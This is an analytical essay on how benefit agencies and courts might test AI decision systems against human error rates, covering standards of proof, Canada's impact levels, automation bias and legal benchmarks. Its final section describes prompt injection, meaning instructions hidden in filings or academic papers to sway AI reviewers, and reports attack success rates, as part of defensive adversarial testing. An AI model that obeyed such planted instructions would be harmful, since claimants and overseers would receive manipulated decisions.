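American courts use three main standards of proof. Most civil cases require a preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not. Some more serious civil matters require clear and convincing evidence, and a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Courts rarely attach percentages to these standards, but federal judges surveyed by C.M.A. McCauliff in 1982 put clear and convincing evidence at about 75% on average and proof beyond reasonable doubt at about 90%. The threshold formula gives 50% when L equals G, 75% when L is three times G, and 90% when L is nine times G.

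In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a preponderance of the evidence was too weak a standard for confining someone to a psychiatric hospital, because the loss of liberty is so serious. But it did not require proof beyond reasonable doubt, partly because psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that a state might never be able to meet that standard. Likewise, a legislature that demands near-certainty about an AI system may in practice be banning it. Legislators who want a ban should enact one openly and spare the agency the cost of the tests.

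The analogy with a trial is imperfect. A criminal court protects the defendant by acquitting when it is in doubt, but if a benefits agency keeps its officials when it is in doubt, their mistakes will still harm some claimants. A court also usually has to reach a verdict on the evidence it has, while an agency can transfer a tenth of its claims to the AI system, collect more evidence and change its mind.

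The percentages also measure different things. An agency can be 99% sure that a system is better than its officials even though the system gets 14 claims in every 100 wrong. A 95% confidence interval does not mean the agency can be 95% sure that the transfer is justified, because the interval accounts for sampling error but not for a flawed reference standard or for claims that change after the test.

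### Canada's four levels

Canada's federal government sets stricter requirements for systems that could do more harm. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has been in force since 2019 and covers software that makes or assists decisions affecting people's rights, privileges or interests. *SCITUS* (2026), a paper on AI risk management in Canada, gives 24 June 2026 as the compliance deadline for existing systems.

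A department first completes the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. They cover matters such as how long a decision's effects last and whether anyone can reverse them. A system's share of the points places it in one of four levels. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* sets out how much outside review each level requires.

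| Level | Share of points | Typical effects | Peer review | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Minor, reversible and brief | None | The system alone |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, probably reversible and short-term | At least one expert | The system alone |
| III | 51–75% | Serious, hard to reverse and continuing | At least one expert | A person makes the final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | Very serious, irreversible and permanent | At least two experts and two independent reports | A person makes the final decision |

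In the formula, the Canadian level is mainly an estimate of L. The Directive does not specify how probable it must be that a transfer is justified. At Levels III and IV, the system may not make a binding decision, however strong the evidence. At Levels I and II, it may decide alone. Blycha and colleagues report that departments must test the data and the model for accuracy at every level, but the Directive sets no minimum accuracy.

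Peer review fills only part of this gap. Reviewers assess the department's documents, and the Government of Canada tells them they don't need to reproduce the system's outputs. A reviewer could therefore find the documents sound without learning how often the system is wrong. Requiring a second expert at Level IV makes it more likely that someone will notice a weakness, but the review itself doesn't correct an inadequate test.

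The scoring also reverses the burden of proof. A department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, so ignorance makes a system look safer. Peer reviewers are supposed to check the answers, but a system that stays at Level I because of unanswered questions has no peer reviewer.

Safeguards can also lower a system's level. If a department earns at least 80% of the available points for measures such as consultation and audit trails, the tool deducts 15% from the risk score. The score of a system with 90 risk points would fall from 53% to 45%, moving it from Level III to Level II, where it may make decisions without a human. The deduction is reasonable if the safeguards work, so the department should have to show how many errors they catch.

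### Different risks within one service

Martin and colleagues argue that the risks of AI vary more within a field such as benefits than between fields. They were criticising a 2023 draft memo from the White House budget office that set the same minimum requirements for any AI that would "control or meaningfully influence" decisions about benefits. The final version, issued in March 2024, moderated the requirements but kept the yes-or-no test for whether they applied.

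Martin and colleagues list nine uses of AI in unemployment claims, from gathering documents into a single file to deciding a claim without human review. Giving claimants a right to opt out makes sense for automated decisions. But if many people opted out of software that only checks forms for blank answers, the agency would have to run two systems, and everyone might wait longer. The examples make the argument plausible, although Martin and colleagues did not measure the risks in different fields.

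The Canadian approach is less open to this criticism because departments assess each system rather than a whole field. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* excludes software that checks whether an applicant has filled in every mandatory field, but includes software that recommends approving or refusing a benefit. It also excludes automated calculations and straightforward legal criteria, such as a minimum age. Excluding calculations is risky because a department that wrongly believed its formula followed the law might never assess it, and Robodebt's central mistake was a calculation.

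Martin and colleagues would match the amount of scrutiny to the system's autonomy. Autonomy matters, but so does what the system does with it. Software that grants claims by itself is more autonomous than software that flags people for suspected fraud, yet a false flag can hurt a claimant far more than a mistaken payment. Even a single system can need several standards. The benefits agency might set these:

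| Decision the system would make | Assumed size of L compared with G | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Granting a claim under a fixed income limit | Equal | Above 50% |
| Refusing such a claim, with payments during any appeal | 3 times | Above 75% |
| Refusing it without payments during an appeal | 9 times | Above 90% |
| Stopping the only income of an existing recipient who no longer meets the limit | 19 times | Above 95% |

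If the agency were 80% sure in each case that the AI system was good enough, it could let the system grant claims, and refuse them as long as the agency paid claimants while they appealed. Officials would keep the other two decisions until the agency had better evidence or had found a way to make mistakes less harmful.

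## Measuring how often human decision-makers are wrong

We have so far assumed that the benefits agency's officials wrongly deny 8 claims in every 100. A real agency would have to measure that figure.

Legal decisions can rarely be checked against a known correct answer. A hospital can check a quick virus test against a slower, more reliable one, but no test can show whether someone is unable to do "any substantial gainful activity", the standard in American disability law. Glaze, Ho and colleagues (2022) explain in *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* that the US Social Security Administration finds accuracy hard to verify because both its policies and the medical evidence leave room for interpretation. The Department of Veterans Affairs has acknowledged that equally competent officials could reach different decisions on the same evidence, according to *Veterans' Benefits*, a 2002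 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

An agency therefore has to choose a substitute, such as appeal outcomes, agreement between officials, an expert panel's judgment, or later events. These can give very different estimates of how often the same officials are wrong.

### Appeals

Suppose the benefits agency's officials refuse 40,000 claims a year and 8,000 of those refusals, or 20%, are wrong. If 4,000 people appeal and 2,400 win, the agency could report that 60% of appealed refusals were wrong, or that appeals overturned only 6% of all refusals. Neither figure matches the 20% error rate. Even if everyone who won had been wrongly refused, another 5,600 wrongly refused people never got their money.

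Measures of accuracy can differ widely, as they did at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which rules on disputed benefit claims. For over a decade, the Board told Congress and the public that 91–95% of its decisions were accurate. Veterans who lose there can appeal to a separate court. According to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019), when veterans appealed decisions that the Board's own reviewers had found free of error, the court sent back nearly three-quarters of them.

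The Board's figure came from its quality review programme. For nearly 15 years, the Board randomly picked 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions and gave them to a team of full-time attorneys. If the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct it before issuing the decision. The random selection created a natural experiment. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) used data on nearly 600,000 cases to compare reviewed and unreviewed decisions. Review had no appreciable effect on how many decisions veterans appealed or the court reversed.

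Two of the researchers wrote in SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* that the reviewers found defective reasoning at one-sixth of the court's rate in the same decisions. Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues conclude in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* that the Board used the programme to satisfy Congress with an appearance of accuracy.

The programme's later history is little more reassuring. GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023) describes reviewers who count only "undebatable" errors and judges who are free to ignore their findings. The Board did not check whether anyone corrected the errors before the decisions went out. Two decades earlier, GAO had criticised the Board's measure for the opposite fault. It counted formatting mistakes, which made the Board's decisions look less accurate than they were.

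The court's figures are also a poor measure of the error rate. About three-quarters of its reasons for returning cases concerned inadequate explanations, and a badly explained refusal may still be the right result. In *Misunderstanding Chenery*, Ridgway and Ames (2018) argue that most of the court's output is wasted effort. Ames had led the Board's quality review office and also co-wrote the study of its failure, so he criticised both measures. The share of veterans who got the wrong result could be anywhere between the Board's 6% and the court's 75%, which is too wide a range to compare with an AI system's error rate.

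### Agreement between decision-makers

Researchers can learn something about errors without knowing any correct answers, by checking whether similar people get similar decisions. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag did this for people seeking asylum in the United States in *Refugee Roulette* (2007). They examined decisions at four levels, from the first interview to the federal appeals courts, including about 140,000 by immigration judges.

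Between January 2000 and August 2004, judges granted asylum to 54% of applicants in San Francisco and 12% in Atlanta. Reason's *Oh, to Be Chinese in Orlando* points out that some of this gap may reflect different mixes of nationalities. But nationality can't explain the gap in Miami, where one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another in the same building granted it to 88%. *Asylum grant rates by judge's gender and previous work experience* (Pickens, 2019) reports that female judges granted 54% of cases and male judges 37%. More recently, the Star Tribune reported that two judges in the same Minnesota court had approved 60% and 11% of asylum cases over five years.

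Such gaps imply a minimum error rate. Suppose the two Miami judges heard similar cases and each case had one correct answer. If 5% of applicants deserved asylum, the generous judge wrongly granted it in at least 83 of every 100 cases. If 88% deserved it, the strict judge wrongly refused it in at least 83. For any figure in between, the two judges' errors add up to at least 83, so they average at least 41.5 errors per 100 cases. The calculation doesn't show which judge was worse. It also fails if the law allows either answer, in which case the applicants were treated unequally but neither decision was necessarily a mistake.

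An agency can measure consistency more directly by giving the same files to two officials who work separately. If each official is wrong on 14% of claims and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on about 24% of claims (2 × 0.14 × 0.86). But if both were trained to misread the same rule, they will agree on the wrong answer. Disagreement therefore reveals some errors but misses those the officials share. This matters when comparing officials with an AI system, which might look perfectly consistent while giving the same wrong answer every time.

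GAO recommended in 2023 that the veterans' board study the consistency of its judges. This was the only one of GAO's four recommendations that the board rejected.

### Expert panels

A panel of experts comes closest to showing an agency whether well-informed people with enough time would have made the same decision. The experts must not see the official's decision. Reviewers at the veterans' board read a colleague's finished draft and looked for indisputable mistakes, so they may have approved many drafts whose outcome they would not have chosen.

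The benefits agency could give three experts the same 400 claims, with only the evidence the official had, and ask each to decide alone. Suppose the experts are unanimous on 340 claims and split on 60. An official who disagreed with a unanimous panel was very probably wrong. When the panel split, scoring by majority vote would count an official as wrong for agreeing with the dissenting expert. Leaving out the split claims would remove the hard cases and make both the officials and the AI system look more accurate. The agency should report the two groups separately, for the officials and for the AI system.

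Asking people whether a rule was broken can produce different answers from asking them about the facts. *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023) compares people who labelled factual features, such as whether a dog looked aggressive, with people who judged whether the same picture broke a rule against aggressive dogs. The factual labels implied more violations than people found when they judged the rule directly. A panel should therefore decide whether the claimant is entitled to the benefit instead of completing a checklist of facts, which could produce a stricter standard than the one officials apply.

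Panels are expensive, and their members may share the agency's blind spots, though including a lawyer who represents claimants would help with that. Hugo Benítez-Silva, Moshe Buchinsky and John Rust instead compared final Social Security disability decisions with what applicants had said in a national survey about their ability to work. They estimated that about 20% of the people awarded benefits were not disabled and 60% of those refused were disabled. These figures depend on applicants' descriptions of themselves being right on average, and someone who has just lost a claim may have reason to emphasise an illness.

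Software can find some errors more cheaply. The Social Security Administration's Insight tool reads draft decisions and checks for about 30 possible problems. For example, it can compare an age rule cited in the draft with the claimant's date of birth. Insight doesn't decide claims, and the agency tells staff to treat its alerts as a starting point. Automatic checks suit inadvertent errors, and Glaze and colleagues report that the agency's appeals office had found from its case data that nearly all errors were inadvertent, probably because staff took shortcuts that usually worked.

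Social Security's internal studies link Insight to better and faster work, but Glaze and colleagues say formal evaluation of its effect on accuracy has been limited. Insight's alerts also concern the written decision, so if the judge believed the wrong doctor, a draft could pass every check and still refuse benefits to someone who can't work.

### Later events and the problem of missing outcomes

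Some decisions depend on a prediction that events later confirm or refute. A bail judge, for instance, must predict whether a defendant will return to court. Later events show how accurate the prediction was, but not whether the judge applied the law correctly. The record of those events may also be faulty. If police patrol one district more heavily, they will arrest people there more often for the same behaviour.

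Measured human accuracy also depends on the conditions of the test. Dressel and Farid asked 400 people online to predict from short descriptions whether defendants would reoffend within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time, against 65% for COMPAS, a commercial risk score. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) reproduced this result but found that algorithms did clearly better than people when participants no longer learned the correct answer after each case. Judges almost never get such prompt feedback, so the original experiment probably overstated how accurate people would be at work.

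A decision can prevent anyone from learning whether it was right. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this "selective labels" problem while advising a company that made small loans. When the company's officers approved a loan that the AI system would have refused, the company could see whether the borrower repaid, but when they refused a loan that the system would have approved, it couldn't observe whether the borrower would have repaid.

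Jon Kleinberg and colleagues faced the same problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), their study of bail in New York City. They trained an algorithm to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court, but they knew the outcome only for people whom judges had released. To get around this, they compared more lenient judges with stricter ones, relying on the fact that courts assign cases more or less at random.

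To illustrate their method with invented numbers, suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 70 of 100 similar ones. The algorithm selects the 20 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90, and the researchers treat those 20 as if they had stayed in jail. The remaining 70 really were released, so the researchers know how many missed court. If 12 of the strict judge's 70 missed court and only 9 of the algorithm's 70 did, the algorithm was better at choosing whom to detain.

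The real comparison favoured the algorithm. In a separate simulation, which also estimated how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, the algorithm cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing failures to appear. No New York judge has had to follow the algorithm.

Critics have questioned whether judges were wrong to release the people the algorithm would have detained. A judge may release a risky defendant because jail would leave a child without a carer. UChicago Crime Lab (2024) explains that researchers don't know what judges want to achieve, and that judges may see things in court that the data omit. A release that looks like poor prediction might be a deliberate choice. Ashesh Rambachan developed a test meant to distinguish prediction errors from deliberate choices, and estimated that at least 20%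 of New York City's judges made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. That supports Kleinberg and colleagues' basic finding, though many judges may still predict well.

Judges may also differ in more than leniency. Economists who use differences in leniency often assume that a lenient judge would release everyone a strict judge would, plus some others. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (2024) reports that Chan, Gentzkow and Yu have argued that the standard form of this assumption implies that all judges are equally skilled. Kleinberg and colleagues' comparison has a related weakness. If the lenient judge was unusually good at spotting the 10 most dangerous defendants, the algorithm started with a safer group, and the comparison credits it with the judge's skill.

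The benefits agency can check its refusals without first paying the claimants, for example by sending an investigator to verify the income of 400 randomly chosen people whose claims it refused. A court cannot find out whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court without releasing the defendant. However, agencies often investigate only the people they pay, so they don't learn how many of their refusals were wrong.

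### Officials with AI advice

If officials already work from AI recommendations, the error rate measured before they did so no longer applies. The AI system may correct some of their mistakes and introduce others, so the agency has to measure the error rate of officials with AI advice as a separate basis for comparison.

This comparison is possible even when some outcomes are missing. D'Amour's article explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who applied it to a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Suppose a lender randomly divides 2,000 applicants equally between two groups of loan officers, one working alone and the other with AI advice. The officers working alone refuse 300 loans, and 70 of their approved borrowers default. Those with AI advice refuse 280, and 60 default. Let B be the unknown number of applicants in each group who would default if everyone got a loan. The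 officers working alone correctly refused B − 70 people, so they wrongly refused 300 − (B − 70), or 370 − B. With AI advice, the number wrongly refused is 280 − (B − 60), or 340 − B. B cancels out when the lender subtracts one number from the other, so it can estimate that AI advice reduced wrong refusals by 30 without knowing how many either group made.

The same method doesn't work for an AI system deciding alone. If it would approve 100 applicants whom officers refused, anywhere from none to all of them might default. D'Amour shows that a trial can narrow this range but not eliminate it. A finding that officials do better with AI advice is therefore not evidence that the AI system would do better without them.

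### How often sign-off catches a wrong output

Requiring officials to sign off on an AI system's recommendations improves decisions only if the officials correct more mistakes than they add. Suppose the system is wrong on 14 of every 100 claims, and officials correct 30% of those errors but wrongly override 2% of the correct recommendations. They remove 4.2 errors and add 1.7, leaving 11.5. If they wrongly override 5% instead, they add 4.3 errors, leaving 14.1, slightly more than the system makes alone. An agency that records only how often officials disagree with the system can't tell whether sign-off is reducing errors or adding them.

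People often follow a machine's advice even when the evidence in front of them contradicts it, a tendency known as automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated about 20% correctly and the most experienced about 46%.

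Newer studies suggest that people still follow bad AI advice, even when they have had training or the AI is modern. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan with 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. Doctors who received advice with planted errors in three cases scored about 73%, compared with 85% for those who received error-free advice. The same year, the European Commission's research centre published an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI system as a fair one.

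Explanations may not help much either. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* found that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

Some evidence points the other way. In Dutch experiments by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, people were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than the same prediction from a human expert. At a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault made a risk tool display some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Those staff had other information about the family and had spoken to the caller. An official who sees only the AI system's summary of a claim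 is much less likely to notice a mistake.

Officials who sign off on an AI system's decisions may also catch a smaller share of its errors as the system improves. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when 1% did. An agency that tests its officials by planting errors should therefore make those errors about as rare as the system's real ones. If it plants one in every third file, the test will overstate the share of real errors that officials catch.

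### When an advisory system needs the evidence of a binding one

Based on a review of 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms, Green argues that agencies should have to show that such oversight works before relying on it. Writing about the EU's AI Act, Walter (2023) similarly argues that institutions should use human monitors only where they have proved effective at preventing harm.

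Policymakers have not generally adopted this rule. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), warns that human oversight can give unfounded confidence to both the organisations that use automated systems and the people affected. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, observes that human review is nevertheless becoming the default safeguard in American proposals for government AI.

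Sign-off can serve other purposes, such as leaving a person who can answer for the decision or refuse an unlawful order, but these don't reduce the number of wrong decisions. If the benefits agency's AI system would wrongly refuse 5,000 people a year without any check, and officials catch a tenth of those mistakes, 4,500 people will still lose their benefits even though the system is officially only advisory. Most of the harm would begin when the agency introduced the recommendations, not when it later made them binding. The EU's Court of Justice reasoned similarly in *SCHUFA* when it looked past the lender's formal role.

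An agency could give an AI system decision authority without ever showing that the system is accurate. It might introduce the system's advice with little testing, arguing that officials make the decisions, and later make the output binding because officials rarely disagree with it. Unless the agency has measured how many of the system's errors officials catch and found the share to be high, it should require the same evidence of accuracy before introducing the advice as it would before letting the system decide.

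The agency should also measure its officials' unaided error rate before they start using the advisory system. Otherwise, if the advice makes their decisions worse, a binding AI system could match the advised officials' error rate and still leave claimants worse off than before the agency used AI.

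## Testing before use: benchmarks and adversarial tests

Once the benefits agency knows how often its officials are wrong, it needs comparable figures for the AI system. It can begin without affecting any claimant by running the system on old claims that experts have decided independently and paying people to try to make it err.

### How a legal benchmark works

To test a model with a benchmark, researchers collect test cases, decide the correct answer to each, run the model on them and count the answers that match. Counting is easy when there are only a few possible answers, such as "grant" and "refuse". Many of the 162 tasks in LegalBench, which computer scientists and lawyers published in 2023, are like this, including identifying the type of a contract clause.

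Legal advice is harder to score because many different answers can be good. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese law, scores answers on legal accuracy, reasoning, completeness, clarity, safety and whether they do what the question asked. In Salinas et al. (2026), law professors wrote short answers to questions about contract law, then chose between anonymous answers by their colleagues and by Google's models. They generally preferred the models' answers, and flagged 3.53% of them as harmful, compared with 12.06% of the professors' answers. But they were judging which answer would help a student more, so the study doesn't show how often the professors' or the models' answers were legally wrong.

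Scores have risen quickly. In October 2023 the law firm Linklaters tested four models on English law, and the best scored 4.4 out of 10. In the firm's second round, *The LinksAI English law benchmark (Version 2)*, the best model scored 6.4, though two of the ten marks were for clarity, which a wrong answer can also get. By June 2026 several general-purpose models scored above 73% on *LexRubric*, and general-purpose models beat most models built specifically for law.

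Developers release models faster than researchers publish results on legal tests, so most of these scores are for models that developers have since replaced. An agency choosing a system in December 2026 can't count on finding a published score for the exact model it would buy, so it has to run its own test.

### Two cases that real judges had already decided

A test score means little without something to compare it with. For a comparison, Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, reused an experiment in which other researchers had asked 31 American federal judges to decide an appeal. Eric Posner is a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran is an independent researcher.

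The appeal concerned a general who had supplied an army that committed war crimes. Each judge read an earlier ruling that favoured either upholding or overturning the general's conviction. The researchers also varied whether the general regretted the war or ridiculed the tribunal, a difference they considered legally irrelevant. The judges did not follow the earlier ruling, but they were more lenient towards the repentant general.

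Unlike the judges, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, followed the earlier ruling and ignored the general's character over 100 runs. When the ruling favoured conviction and the general was repentant, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while the judges upheld it 40% of the time. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment also tended to follow the ruling.

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, then used a more ordinary case, which Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. A woman is badly hurt in a car her friend is driving, and the judge must decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law governs her damages. A court has valued her pain and similar losses at $750,000, but Kansas caps such damages at $250,000.

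Participants had to apply either Wyoming's rule, which selects the law of the state where the accident happened, or South Dakota's looser standard, which selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann treated the state where both people lived as the correct answer under South Dakota's standard. They varied the legal test, the location of the accident and which person deserved more sympathy, producing eight versions of the case.

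The judges gave the designated answer 52% of the time. GPT-5 gave it in all 200 runs, 25 for each version.

| Decision-maker | Designated answer given | Where the errors fell |
|---|---|---|
| 61 federal judges | 52% | More often under the standard than the rule |
| GPT-5 | 100% | No errors |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | No errors |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | More often under the standard |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Only under the standard |
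| o4-mini | 79% | Depended on where the accident happened |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% | More often under the standard, and often avoided the cap |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% | Often avoided the cap |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | Every run under the rule |

The strongest models had clearly improved, but the judges' 52% should be interpreted carefully because it combines results under two legal tests. Only 13 judges applied Wyoming's clear rule, and 10 of them (77%) got it right, compared with 100% for AI. With so few judges, the 95% confidence interval for the 77% runs from about 50% to 92%. The other 48 judges applied the South Dakota standard, and 22 gave the designated answer. The judges also had only 50 minutes and no clerks or colleagues to consult.

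GPT-5's 200 runs show that one model consistently resolves one dispute in the designated way. They are not equivalent to 200 judges or 200 cases, and they are weak evidence of how often the model would be right in other disputes.

### Whether stricter rule-following is better judging

Posner and Saran don't conclude that GPT-5 is the better judge. Under the designated answers, the Kansas cap applied in 46% of the judges' cases, but the judges applied it in only 31%. They may have thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman most of her damages. South Dakota's standard also lets a judge weigh several connections with each state, and Posner and Saran doubt that it leads to a single answer. One judge chose Kansas law because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment all took place there, which looks more like ordinary legal judgment than a mistake.

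Legal realists, who study how judges decide in practice, have long argued that judges depart from strict rules for reasons of justice and policy, and that this may benefit the law. In an April 2026 lecture, described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner noted that law students also apply rules rigidly and asked whether his audience would want them to be judges.

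That defence covers only some of the judges' departures. Under the South Dakota standard, 17 judges chose Nebraska when the designated answer was Kansas. Nine of them had looked at where the two people lived after the accident, although the legal test is where they lived when it happened. That is a plain mistake, even if some people would find the result fairer. None of the 17 mentioned the cap in their reasons, so nobody can tell how many were deliberately avoiding it.

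GPT-5's strictness is an advantage where the decision-maker has no discretion, as with a fixed income limit. Where the law allows discretion, a benchmark that counts every departure from the rule as an error favors one view of how that discretion should be used. An agency that wants a more flexible system may not be able to get one through prompting, since Posner and Saran report that they tried to prompt GPT-4o to decide like experienced judges and failed.

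### Why a high score may not carry over to real claims

A model's training data may include the test cases and their answers, a problem known as contamination. Its score then partly measures memory. Posner and Saran asked their model to identify the source of the car-accident materials and to continue a real judgment that struck down the Kansas cap in 2019. It failed at both, and more than once confidently attributed the materials to the wrong law professor. These results are reassuring but not conclusive, because a model can learn from a text that it can't recite.

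A safer method is to use cases that courts decided after the model came out. *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested four models on every case argued in the US Supreme Court term that began in October 2025, after all four had been released. The benefits agency's claim files are confidential, so a developer is unlikely to have trained on them. But if the agency gave all its test claims to the supplier, the supplier could adjust the system to pass.

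Stillwell and Harrington also found that the usual measures exaggerated the models' ability, because much of the models' accuracy in predicting individual justices' votes reflected the Court's normal ideological divisions rather than analysis of the case. The agency could overestimate its own system in a similar way. If 60% of its test claims are valid, a system that grants every claim will score 60%, so the agency should always report the score that such a simple rule would get.

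A benchmark's answer key can also be a problem. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared models' criminal sentences with the average of the sentences judges chose, because nobody knows the correct sentence. Every model came closer to that average than the judges did. But if three judges choose two, four and six years, a model that chooses four matches the average even if two years would have been right. The result is good evidence that the models are consistent but much weaker evidence that they are accurate.

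Wang et al. (*Know Your Limits*) relabelled part of a contract benchmark and found that many conclusions a lawyer would accept do not follow strictly from the contract's words. Even on contract questions, then, the same answers could score well or badly depending on whether the benchmark's builders preferred a strict reading or a lawyer's.

Test questions are also tidier than real files. On *LexRubric*, most strong models did better on exam questions than on requests for legal advice. An exam question gives the relevant facts and leaves out most of the others. A real claimant might send a blurred photograph of a payslip, a medical report with a page missing and an explanation that doesn't answer the question asked. The agency should test the system on real files as they arrived.

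An average score can hide where a model's errors fall. GPT-4.1 scored 50% overall, but it was right every time under South Dakota's standard and wrong every time under Wyoming's rule, apparently because it always chose the state where both people lived. GPT-4o made errors only under the standard when the two people lived in Kansas, and it was wrong in about two out of five of those runs.

Rare severe errors are even easier to miss. Suppose 200 of the benefits agency's 100,000 yearly claims come from people who would lose their homes if refused, and the system wrongly refuses all of them. A random benchmark of 1,000 claims would include about two such people, so these errors would lower the score by only 0.2 percentage points. The benchmark would also have a 13% chance of including none. The agency should therefore build a separate test set of claims where a mistake would be severe. If the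 system made no errors on 300 such claims, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for its error rate on them would be about 1%.

Finally, the score may measure a different system from the one the agency will use. In the war-crimes experiment, GPT-4o could not process the full trial judgment of about 164,000 words, so it first wrote a summary and then decided from that. A different summary might have led to a different decision. At the benefits agency, the scanning software, written instructions and database searches could all change an outcome, so testers need to run the whole system.

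Institutions also need to test the system again whenever the model changes. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 about a year after GPT-4o, and an institution that upgraded would have gone from a model that always followed the Wyoming rule in the car-accident case to one that never did.

### Rules that ask for error rates nobody has

Courts and lawyers' associations increasingly ask for this kind of evidence but often have none to offer. In *From Process to Evidence* (2026), James Bryan Williams, who works at a New York appeal court, examined the rules, reports and training materials on AI for the state's lawyers, judges and court staff. These documents mainly concern AI tools for research and drafting, not AI systems that decide cases.

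Trainers tell New York lawyers to ask whether a tool has a known error rate and whether that rate is acceptable. A bar association has told legal aid organisations in a report to measure their own error rates, though it also acknowledges that independent studies and benchmarks are not available. Williams found some published tests, but each covers only a few tools and tasks at a single point in time, and their methods differ too much for comparison.

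Williams argues that institutions have used procedure in place of the missing evidence. They require training, written policies and human review, all of which an auditor can check without learning how often a tool is wrong. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (2026), a law firm's policy required its lawyers to verify AI output independently, but one of them still filed documents containing invented material. The court ordered the lawyer to take training courses. New York's court technology division approves AI tools for staff, but its approval means only that a tool is technologically safe, not that it is suitable for a particular legal task.

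Human review also catches some errors more easily than others. A reviewer can look up a citation to see whether it exists, but has to redo the research to find out whether the tool missed an important case.

Williams identifies one legal task with good evidence, electronic discovery, in which software searches large collections of documents for those relevant to a lawsuit. Courts have accepted this for over a decade because experts can label a sample of the documents and estimate what share of the relevant ones the software found. Williams thinks this way of testing doesn't transfer to AI-written documents, because each is unique and checking it can take as much work as writing it.

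For testing purposes, deciding a benefits claim is more like electronic discovery than drafting a legal brief. The system either grants or refuses each claim, a panel can independently decide a sample of the same claims, and the agency wants to know the error rate. The panel's work would cost more than labelling documents, but an agency should still measure a system that decides claims, even though error rates are lacking for drafting tools. Courts could share some of the work. Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, proposes a secure, judiciary-controlled environment where courts could test the most advanced models.

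### Testing against people who want to win

Claimants and litigants have a reason to influence the decision-maker, and some will try dishonest methods. Adversarial testers try those methods, with permission, on a copy of the system.

One adversarial test is to plant instructions in filings and see whether the system follows them. A language model receives both its instructions and the documents it must assess as text, so it may treat a passage in a document as an instruction. Security researchers call attempts to exploit this "prompt injection". The passage may be invisible to an official who reads the same document. In 2025 the news organisation Nikkei found 17 academic papers containing hidden instructions to give positive reviews, evidently aimed at reviewers who used AI. Someone whose income depends on a legal decision has at least as strong a motive to hide instructions in a filing.

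Testers can submit the same file with and without a planted passage meant to manipulate the system, and count how often the outcome changes. In November 2025 Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 4.5 against a set of strong attacks compiled by the security company Gray Swan. A single attempt succeeded about 5% of the time. At least one attempt succeeded about a third of the time when attackers had ten tries, and 63% of the time when they had 100. These were not legal tasks, and later models may resist better. But an agency that reported only the single-attempt rate would greatly understate how often a claimant who kept trying could succeed.

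Another test changes details that should not affect the decision, such as a claimant's name, the order of the documents or the wording of a sentence. Posner and Saran ran a test of this kind with sympathetic and unsympathetic versions of their car-accident case, and GPT-5's decisions were the same in both.

Other studies found models less stable. Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme repeatedly gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 the same legal disputes in identical wording, with the setting for random variation at zero. Some models gave inconsistent answers to as many as half the questions. *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) found that changing a question's format could reverse a model's conclusion about what a legal text means. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) argues that such fragile results make models unfit for use in judges' chambers.

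GPT-5 gave the same answers when Posner and Saran changed its instructions, so newer models may be less sensitive to such changes, at least when the rule clearly favors one outcome. The agency should concentrate its testing on borderline claims, where a small change in wording is most likely to alter the result.

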